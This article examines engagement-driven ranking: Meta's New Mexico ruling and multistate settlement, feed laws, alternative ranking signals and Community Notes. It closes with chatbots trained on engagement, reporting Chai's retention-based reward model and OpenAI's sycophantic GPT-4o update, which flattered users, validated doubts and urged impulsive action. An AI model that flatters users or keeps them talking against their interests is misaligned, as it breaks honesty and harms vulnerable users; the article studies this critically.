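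Ward adjusted for the other factors recorded in a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils and also drew on medical studies. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the depression or the scrolling came first, so Ward's argument depends heavily on the medical studies.

The experiments on adults allow a rough check of Ward's 26% estimate. If 30% of people have symptoms of depression, and a break from social media improved everybody's mood by 0.09 standard deviations, a bell curve implies that the share would fall to about 27%. Most researchers would call that effect small, but it would remove about a tenth of all cases. Ward's 26% would need an improvement of about 0.24 standard deviations, nearly three times as large. That is well above what the best experiments have found, though teenagers may be that much more sensitive, and years of use may do more damage than a month's break can undo.

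Three experts called by Meta testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. Biedscheid rejected their approach as too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including the testimony of a psychiatrist who treats children in the state. The disagreement is partly about standards of proof. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction on causation, which he used as a guide, a cause "need not be the only explanation" for an injury. A modest contribution to a widespread problem can meet that test even if scientists are unsure how large it is.

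### What the evidence showed about ranking

Most of the figures before the judge concerned social media in general, and teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's apps. There was less evidence about ranking itself. Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on recommendation algorithms, testified that Meta optimises for engagement for all users, including teenagers. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Another, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. None of this evidence compares teenagers with and without a ranked feed.

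The case against recommendations is much stronger for sexual exploitation. Instagram and Facebook suggest accounts to follow as well as posts to read, so the recommender itself creates the contact, and its role does not have to be inferred from users' average moods. In June 2019 an internal Meta document found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who cultivate children for abuse. In an internal chat in 2020, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, told a court that a system that is good at connecting people with their interests will also do so for a man whose interest is little girls.

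### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. Meta must also turn off most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. But he granted no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", and left autoplay and infinite scroll in place.

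He gave several reasons:

- The state's requests on algorithms were too vague to measure, and would have interfered unreasonably with Meta's business.
- Changing how the feed presents posts would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.
- Meta was the only company in the case. Restrictions on features that the whole industry uses could damage it badly.

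The second reason is in tension with the rest of the decision. To hold Meta liable, Biedscheid ruled that Section 230 didn't apply because the case was about the platform's design, and he counted recommendations as part of that design. But in deciding the remedy, he treated recommendations as a way of presenting other people's content. A court could perhaps defend both positions, since paying for past harm restricts speech less than an order to redesign a feed, but Biedscheid doesn't explain the difference at any length.

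The order does restrict one recommender, by barring Meta from recommending a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with that minor. This removes certain candidates before the system scores them, but does not change the objective used to score the rest.

PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta has said it will appeal.

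### The settlement with the states

A larger case ended the same month without a decision on the facts. The states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use, misleading families about the risks and collecting data on children under 13. Meta had asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) to dismiss claims of deception, unfairness and breaches of children's privacy law before trial, but the trial began on 18 August. Eight days later the two sides announced a settlement. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists 51 attorneys general in the coalition, representing every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas, as well as the District of Columbia and three territories.

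Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers turned the agreement into a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, on the day it was announced. It took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The main limits are therefore due by late February 2027. They differ from the New Mexico order in several ways:

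| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | No notifications from 10pm to 7am, with exceptions | The same hours by default, and no access from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows it |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Feed | No change to the algorithm | Optional feed without personalisation |
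| Oversight | Reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor |

The settlement's limit of two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month, which for most families is tighter than New Mexico's monthly cap of 90 hours. A teenager in New Mexico could spend nine hours a day on Instagram for ten days before reaching that cap. But the New Mexico cap has no exception for parents who agree to more.

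The auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will see summaries of the findings. This could be the most useful term for researchers, who have mostly had to study Meta's systems with data the company chose to share.

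Meta's payments could reach $17.2 billion over ten years, but the privacy group EPIC notes that about 30% of the total, or roughly $5 billion, is due only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching restrictions and make payments of their own. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit also drops to one hour and the night block widens to run from 10pm to 7am. These conditions partly address Biedscheid's worry that strict rules for one company would send teenagers to another.

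Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement despite reservations. She doubted that the conditional payments would ever fall due, since the other companies weren't parties to the case. The legal newspaper Daily Journal reports that she also worried about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts.

### Does the settlement change the objective?

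None of the terms the states have announced requires Meta to stop ranking by predicted engagement. The closest is the optional chronological feed, which teenagers have to choose unless a parent makes it their default. Everyone else keeps the ranked feed, with whatever weights Meta gives it. Even with like counts hidden, Meta can still record likes and use them to train its models.

The time limit weakens the incentive to maximise time spent. Suppose three teenagers would use the apps for 40, 100 and 200 minutes a day, and a new ranking formula would raise each figure by a tenth. Without a limit, the company gains 34 minutes a day. With a two-hour limit, the third teenager is already at the maximum, so the gain falls to 14 minutes. The heaviest user, who is probably most at risk, no longer adds to the gain measured in an A/B test. But the company can still gain by drawing in lighter users,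 and by filling the permitted two hours with whatever gets the most clicks.

An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests that limits can work, but its participants were adults who set their own. Teenagers may try harder to get around limits set by a company and a parent.

The judgment also reaches platforms that Meta may launch later. Its rules for these exclude services whose main function is a chatbot.

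### Laws on addictive feeds

Legislators have gone further than the courts. California's Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors a feed that uses information about them to select posts, unless a parent consents. New York passed a similar law that year. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. Both laws make an unpersonalised feed the default for minors, whereas the Meta settlement makes it an option.

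In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the California law stand but blocked its rule on hiding like counts, because the rule singled out a particular kind of content. A year later Meta agreed to much the same rule in a settlement, where companies can accept terms that a state might be unable to impose on them.

The appeals court also held that NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case, couldn't argue for all its members at once, because whether a feed counts as speech depends on how it works. Meta (2025) then filed its own suit against California that November, arguing that the restrictions on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment. In its complaint, Meta stresses that people use its services to discuss politics and public health as well as for entertainment.

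In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts according to its own standards as protected expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. It expressly left open whether this applies to a feed that responds solely to how users behave online. A feed that only maximised clicks would therefore have the weakest claim to protection. Real feeds also penalise junk news and other unwelcome posts, so companies can reasonably argue that their feeds express a judgement. But companies that argue this risk losing the protection of Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one of the cases that Biedscheid cited, another appeals court ruled that Section 230 doesn't protect a recommendation that is the platform's own expression.

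The European Union regulates the recommender more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer users of all ages at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok should add effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok can contest the preliminary finding, but a final one can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

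Laws that remove personalisation also face a scientific objection. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, a chronological feed cut the time adults spent on Facebook, as legislators want, but also showed them more posts from untrustworthy sources. For teenagers, a chronological feed could mean more spam and more posts from whoever publishes most often, so legislators would do well to measure sleep and mental health as well as time spent, both before and after the change.

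## What have platforms tried in place of engagement?

A chronological feed, which California and New York have made the default for minors, is the simplest alternative to ranking by engagement. Companies have tested it on adults for years, and people who are given it use the service less. In one Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiments run with academics, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

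Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues collected these figures in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), after a one-day workshop with 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Some of their other evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, and some comes only from the reports of unnamed participants, but the paper is probably the broadest public account of what companies have tried. Most companies have kept ranking content and looked for something better than engagement to rank it by.

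### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, according to internal documents that Metz described for CNN. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from leaked documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement.

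The new signal still measured engagement, but with different weights. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, strangers or members of the same group. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which also draws on leaked documents, puts a comment at 15 to 30 points depending on its length.

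A BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from readers criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Facebook gave each comment 15 to 30 points, so together they counted the same as 240,000 to 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. A long insult earned as many points as a long message of sympathy. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

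In tests in August 2018, the change did roughly what Facebook had predicted for its business. Time spent fell, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. Facebook found little sign of the promised benefit to users. It surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom it had kept on the old ranking for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. In another 2018 test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%.

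Political parties told Facebook that its 2018 algorithm change had altered what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties and publishers had their own reasons to complain, since many publishers lost traffic that year. Their accounts are still some of the most direct evidence that authors adapt to a ranking formula, an effect that experiments on individual readers can't measure. Outside researchers found that Republican groups' pages did better after the change, but said they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm (Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

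Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is true of the United States, but it doesn't address the parties' narrower complaint about what the formula rewarded. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, conceded that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and said that Facebook employed a team to limit the damage.

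That team proposed removing "downstream MSI", a bonus for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed the bonus for those subjects in spring 2020. When the team asked to go further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but according to an internal memo he wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth at most 2 points.

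In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and began showing people less politics in general. Meta reversed the second change in January 2025, announcing that it would again rank political posts from accounts people follow much like any other posts. Zuckerberg said users had started asking for political posts again.

### Asking people what they thought

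YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, but people can watch a video to the end and regret it. So it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it calls time spent on videos rated four or five stars "valued watchtime". Only a small fraction of viewings produce a rating, so YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would have answered. It checks the predictions against answers kept out of the training data.

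Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how such a model works for short videos:

1. The app picks viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video just shown matches the user's interests, on a scale of 1 to 5.
2. Engineers convert each answer to a yes or a no.
3. They pair it with what the system already knew, including its predictions of whether this user would like, share or keep watching the video.
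4. A small model learns to predict the answer from that information.
5. The system runs the model on every candidate video and adds the result to the ranking formula, which moves some videos up and others down.

The small model gets much of its information from engagement predictions, so it is partly a way to weight them. For example, if people often finish videos of arguments but say they weren't interested, the model can learn to give less weight to finishing those videos.

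The new model classified 71.5% of answers correctly, compared with 59.5% for Meta's earlier rules. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Predictions for individuals can still be poor. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation.

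People who answer surveys also differ from people who ignore them. Suppose an app surveys 500 heavy users and 500 light users about a video:

| Group | Answers | Said yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Light users | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Of the 60 answers in the table, 44 (73%) are positive. But there are as many light users as heavy users, so the better estimate is the average of the heavy users' 80% and the light users' 40%, or 60%. The usual correction weights each answer by one divided by the chance that such a person responds, so a light user's answer counts five times as much as a heavy user's.

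This works only for differences the company has recorded. If light users who hated the video were the most likely to swipe the survey away, even 60% is too high. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google worked on this problem in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*. *USM* (2024) describes a system with a separate model of who submits the survey. In A/B tests, the system reduced the rates at which surveyed users reported sexual or inappropriate videos by 1.4% to 3.9%.

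The wording of the question matters too. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has offered options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Facebook has asked whether a post was good or bad for the world, as well as whether it was "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

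Acting on answers to the "bad for the world" question conflicted more clearly with Facebook's business. Facebook found that its most widely seen posts were more likely than average to be considered bad for the world by users. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the company had trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way and tested demoting them. The test reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. Facebook then approved a weaker version that left more of the posts in place and didn't reduce visits.

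More recently, Meta has looked for a survey question that predicts visits. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to the "worth your time" question made no difference.

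Bakhshi and colleagues then built the predicted answer into the ranking of videos. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, and a penalty if it is below 38%. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. These are improvements for users, but someone with a habit they dislike could truthfully say they are very likely to return, so this question captures stated preference less directly than "worth your time" did.

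YouTube still uses survey answers, an employee confirmed in a 2025 interview reported by Search Engine Journal. But the Mozilla Foundation has argued that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of well-being. YouTube says the importance of each signal varies between users, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the surveys count.

### Judging the content itself

Surveys can't identify every bad recommendation because, as YouTube points out, somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Companies also score content for quality, using paid raters, models trained on the raters' decisions, or simple rules. YouTube's raters assess whether a video is authoritative or "borderline", meaning it comes close to breaking YouTube's rules. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Facebook has used "click gap", which compares a website's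 popularity on Facebook with its traffic from elsewhere.

Quality scores often conflict with engagement in the short run. Two experiments described by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the conflict can disappear if the company waits:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality penalties for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
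| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |

Most experiments that inform launch decisions run for only one or two weeks. A team that relied on them would have kept Facebook's clickbait and YouTube's tabloid videos, and people would eventually have used both services less. These two cases became public through a leak and a company's own account, so they may not be typical. But workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score increase long-term retention.

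Pinterest, where users collect pictures and ideas, has promoted this approach to other companies. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, has warned that engagement ranking can favour the "car crash we can't look away from" (Social Media Today). Pinterest supplements engagement with surveys and manual quality labels (Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*). It has also looked for better kinds of engagement. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a ranking that favours posts people are likely to save and later revisit. This ranking increased the number of active users by 0.1%.

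Quality scores give a platform's raters a lot of influence. After YouTube began to demote borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Their creators had no say, and people can reasonably disagree about which videos count as borderline.

### Agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree, and it relies on users instead of the company's raters. In 2020 Facebook found that comments which appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those which appealed to one side. The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and X shows everyone the notes that win broad enough agreement.

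Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the test. Twitter's first rule displayed a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which a large or well-organised faction could achieve alone. The replacement predicts each rating with the formula

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

where *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If the two viewpoints have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. What remains is *i*ₙ, the note's appeal after allowing for who rated it, and this is its score. The procedure in 2022 was:

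1. Leave out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Find the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Nobody enters anyone's politics. People who rate notes alike end up with similar viewpoints.
3. While doing this, penalise large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on *μ* and the two *i* terms as on the viewpoints. The calculation then attributes ratings to shared viewpoints where it can.
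4. Provisionally label a note helpful if its score is at least 0.40.
5. Remove raters whose early ratings often disagreed with these labels, along with authors of poorly rated notes. Repeat the calculation without them to get the final scores.

Suppose that *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 while 10 have a viewpoint of +1. If we ignore the penalties, two invented notes come out like this:

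| Note | "Helpful" from the 90 | "Helpful" from the 10 | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan jibe | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Plain correction | 72 | 8 | 80% | 0.60 |

The old rule would have displayed the jibe and rejected the correction, and the new rule does the opposite. For the jibe's predicted ratings to be 1 on one side and 0 on the other, *μ* + *i*ₙ must be 0.5, the midpoint, so its score is only 0.3.

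The penalties matter when only one side has rated a note. If all the raters are at −1 and found the note helpful, the formula has to account for 0.8 beyond *μ*. Without the penalties, all of this could go into the note's score. With them, the total penalty is smallest when about 0.13 goes into the score and 0.67 into the viewpoint, so X wouldn't display the note until people on the other side had also approved of it.

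X still represents each viewpoint with a single number, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). In American data, that number may mostly separate left from right. A note on a subject that divides both parties internally could then pass the test even if people on opposite sides of that subject don't agree on the note.

In a Twitter survey in April 2022, people who saw one of the chosen notes were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. An earlier survey gave 41% for the new rule and 22% for the old one, but Twitter had used that survey to choose the rule, so 26% is the more reliable figure. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. The surveys did not test whether the notes were accurate, but *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites research that found notes on misleading posts about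 Covid vaccines were usually of good quality.

Notes also make people less likely to pass a post on. In Twitter's A/B test, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect on a post's overall engagement and spread. They tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts without one that had been spreading in the same way until the note appeared.

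A note reduced later reposts by 46%, but total reposts by only 12%, because most of the sharing had already happened. The delay made a large difference:

| Time before the note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Only 16.9% of the posts ever received a note. X has since made the process faster, so the average effect may now be larger. Other results conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one research team first reported a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with them.

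Community Notes adds labels to posts but does not replace the objective that ranks them. Neither X nor Meta, which has adopted a similar system, automatically reduces the reach of a post with a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). The review also cites evidence that notes lead to angrier replies, and a feed that rewards replies could show the post to more people as a result.

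### Letting users choose

A company could also let people control how their feeds are ranked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls users' settings the most robust evidence of what they value in the long term. But few people change them. Most companies at the 2024 workshop said that no more than a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than the follow button. Research at Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who had turned off the ranked feed at between 1% and 10%.

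Low use of controls doesn't necessarily mean that people are content with the defaults. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. The two figures can't both reflect considered preferences, so many people were evidently just keeping the default. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find.

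Negative feedback from even a few people can improve the feed for others. Facebook's users give it only about 0.5% as often as positive feedback. In 2022, adding a prediction of negative feedback to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

Bluesky goes further by letting anyone run a service that selects and orders posts, which users can add to the app as another feed. A custom feed's builder may still rank posts by likes, but users can switch feeds without losing the people they follow. There is little public evidence on how many people regularly use these feeds. The Bluesky experiment around the 2024 election assigned feeds at random, so it shows how people respond to a different ranking but not how many would seek one out.

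On platforms that don't allow outside rankings, researchers have used browser extensions, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* intercepted the 30 to 50 posts that Facebook, X or Reddit had selected and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. It tested five rankings, three of which came from a competition:

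- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts up if software detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved posts down for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals take positions associated with conservatives, or the reverse.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
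- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible outlets on subjects that interested the user, up to 15% of the feed.

Adding news reduced affective polarisation but worsened people's experience by 0.068 standard deviations. Challenging stereotypes also worsened their experience, by 0.064. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down was the only other change that reduced polarisation, and it did not significantly worsen people's experience, which makes it the most promising of the five rankings.

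With every ranking except Diverse Approval, participants appeared to follow the average pattern, spending less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to pure bridging, significantly reduced time on X and had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit. According to the study's subtitle, the rankings reduce polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which fits the results for X better than those for Facebook. The researchers measured time only on computers and didn't measure advertising revenue.

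### Do companies keep only what is good for business?

One explanation for this record is that a company keeps a replacement only if it doesn't reduce retention or revenue. Facebook's decisions on downstream MSI and "bad for the world" posts fit this well. In both cases, staff had found a way to reduce the harmful content people saw, and managers restricted its use to protect a measure of how much people used Facebook. In the two changes for which companies publicly accepted a loss, each company gave up one measure of engagement for another that it considered more valuable, which makes them weaker counterexamples. YouTube's views fell by 20% when it adopted watch time, and time spent on Facebook fell after the 2018 change.

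Facebook's treatment of politics fits less well. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, and Backstrom said that the harm from using them outweighed the benefit. The company was then under heavy criticism over the attack on the US Capitol. Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethics among companies' reasons for using quality scores. Some of these affect revenue indirectly. YouTube says that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so it loses less money by demoting them than their watch time would suggest.

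Industry veterans writing for Lawfare reject the idea that companies maximise engagement at the expense of everything else, and argue that companies need a healthy platform to last. Their argument is compatible with companies maximising engagement over years instead of weeks. The results for clickbait and tabloid videos suggest that some good replacements fail because companies test them for two weeks, when the benefits take months to appear. Longer tests would save those replacements, but not a change that makes people better off by letting them leave sooner.

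The public evidence can't show how often companies reject a change of that kind. Meta published its two recent survey models after both had increased retention, and it has little reason to publish a model that improved people's feeds but reduced visits. Most of what is known about rejected changes comes from documents that Facebook employees leaked, which cover only that company, up to about 2021. A full list of the ranking changes a company had tested, with the results for users and the business, would show whether managers ever knowingly accept a lasting loss.

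## How did engagement become an objective for chatbots?

Unlike a feed, which can show only what somebody has already posted, a chatbot writes its replies for one person and can produce whatever would keep that person talking. It answers within seconds, and many chatbots can draw on what the user told them weeks ago. The user's next message, or the lack of one, gives the company immediate evidence of how the user reacted to the reply. Because nobody else sees the conversation, outsiders are also less likely to notice a problem than they would be with a public post.

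A language model doesn't pursue engagement by default. Engagement usually becomes an objective through what the company does after the model has learnt to predict text. The company can train the chatbot on how long people talk and whether they return, or on whether they approve of its replies, which may have similar results without anyone intending them. It can also leave the training alone and add features around the model that bring people back.

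### Chai's reward model

Chai Research trained directly on user behaviour and published the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). At the time, its app had millions of daily users, who could chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The team started with a version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, that had been trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made the model bland.

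They then built a reward model, which is a model trained to score a chatbot's replies. It needs examples of good and bad replies to learn from. Paying people to judge them is slow and expensive, so the researchers took the labels from what users did:

- **Continuation:** a reply is good if the user went on to send at least a certain number of further messages. Two worked best.
- **No retry:** a reply is good unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different one.
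- **Stars:** a reply is good if the user gave it enough stars out of four. The app asks for a rating on about 5% of replies.

Suppose that a user gets five replies, asks for a different version of the third, and leaves after the fifth. The first two kinds of label, and a combination of them, come out like this:

| Reply | Continuation | No retry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | good |
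| 2 | good | good | good |
| 3 | good | bad | bad |
| 4 | bad | good | bad |
| 5 | bad | good | bad |

The continuation label marks the last two replies as bad whatever the user's reason for leaving. If the user was tired and the chatbot wished them good night, that reply is labelled bad. A reward model trained on enough of these records could learn to prefer replies that make it harder to leave, although the researchers didn't test for this.

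The training data came from 50 million partial conversations. In most tests, the reward model was about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size. It took the recent conversation as input and estimated the probability that a reply was good. Each time a user sent a message, GPT-J generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

This is very close to how a feed works, except that there are only four candidates instead of several hundred, and they are replies the chatbot has just written.

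Picking the best of four replies has a limited effect on what a chatbot says, because it can only select replies the chatbot would sometimes have given anyway. Suppose 5% of its replies plead with the user to stay, and the reward model always scores these highest. Users would then see a plea whenever the four replies included one, or about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). With 16 candidates, the figure would be 56%. Reinforcement learning could push it towards 100%, because it alters the chatbot itself to make high-scoring replies more likely. Irvine and colleagues describe their method as a first step towards that kind of training.

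### Longer chats and returning users

Chai tested its reward models in A/B tests. A first test measured the length of conversations, usually over twelve hours. The more promising models then went into tests on new users lasting thirty days. One of these compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicts | Length of conversations | Users returning on day 30 |
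|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The table shows relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would have come back on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would raise that to 13.

The model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the gap between the first and third probably isn't. Conversation length was a poor proxy even for retention, which was Chai's own goal.

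Part of the improvement was probably good for users. People ask for a different reply when they are unhappy with the one they got, so a system that avoids such replies gives them fewer bad ones. The star ratings also suggest that avoiding poor replies mattered more than finding outstanding ones. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to find replies with at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to find only four-star replies had no clear effect.

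A user may return because they enjoyed the conversation, or because they are lonely and have nobody else to talk to. Retention metrics record a success in both cases, and Irvine and colleagues didn't ask users whether they were better off. They plausibly assume that captivating replies lead to longer conversations and more visits. But they then treat longer conversations and more visits as evidence that the replies were captivating, which doesn't follow.

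The tests also suggest that companies with more users can do this better. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. The researchers planned to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations. Generating sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%. However, it also quadrupled the cost of writing them, and each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%, so Chai stayed with four.

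### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Developers can train a chatbot on approval without aiming for long conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

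OpenAI trains new versions of ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply is scored on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects which replies the model learns to produce, much as the weights in a ranking formula affect which posts appear in a feed.

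The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose that somebody asks about a weak business plan, and that two possible replies get these invented scores:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

With the main signal alone, the honest reply scores higher. Adding the thumbs signal makes the flattering reply score higher, although the main signal hasn't changed and nobody has asked for flattery. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that the combined changes weakened the main signal's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published the weights it gave the signals.

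The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

### How the update passed its tests

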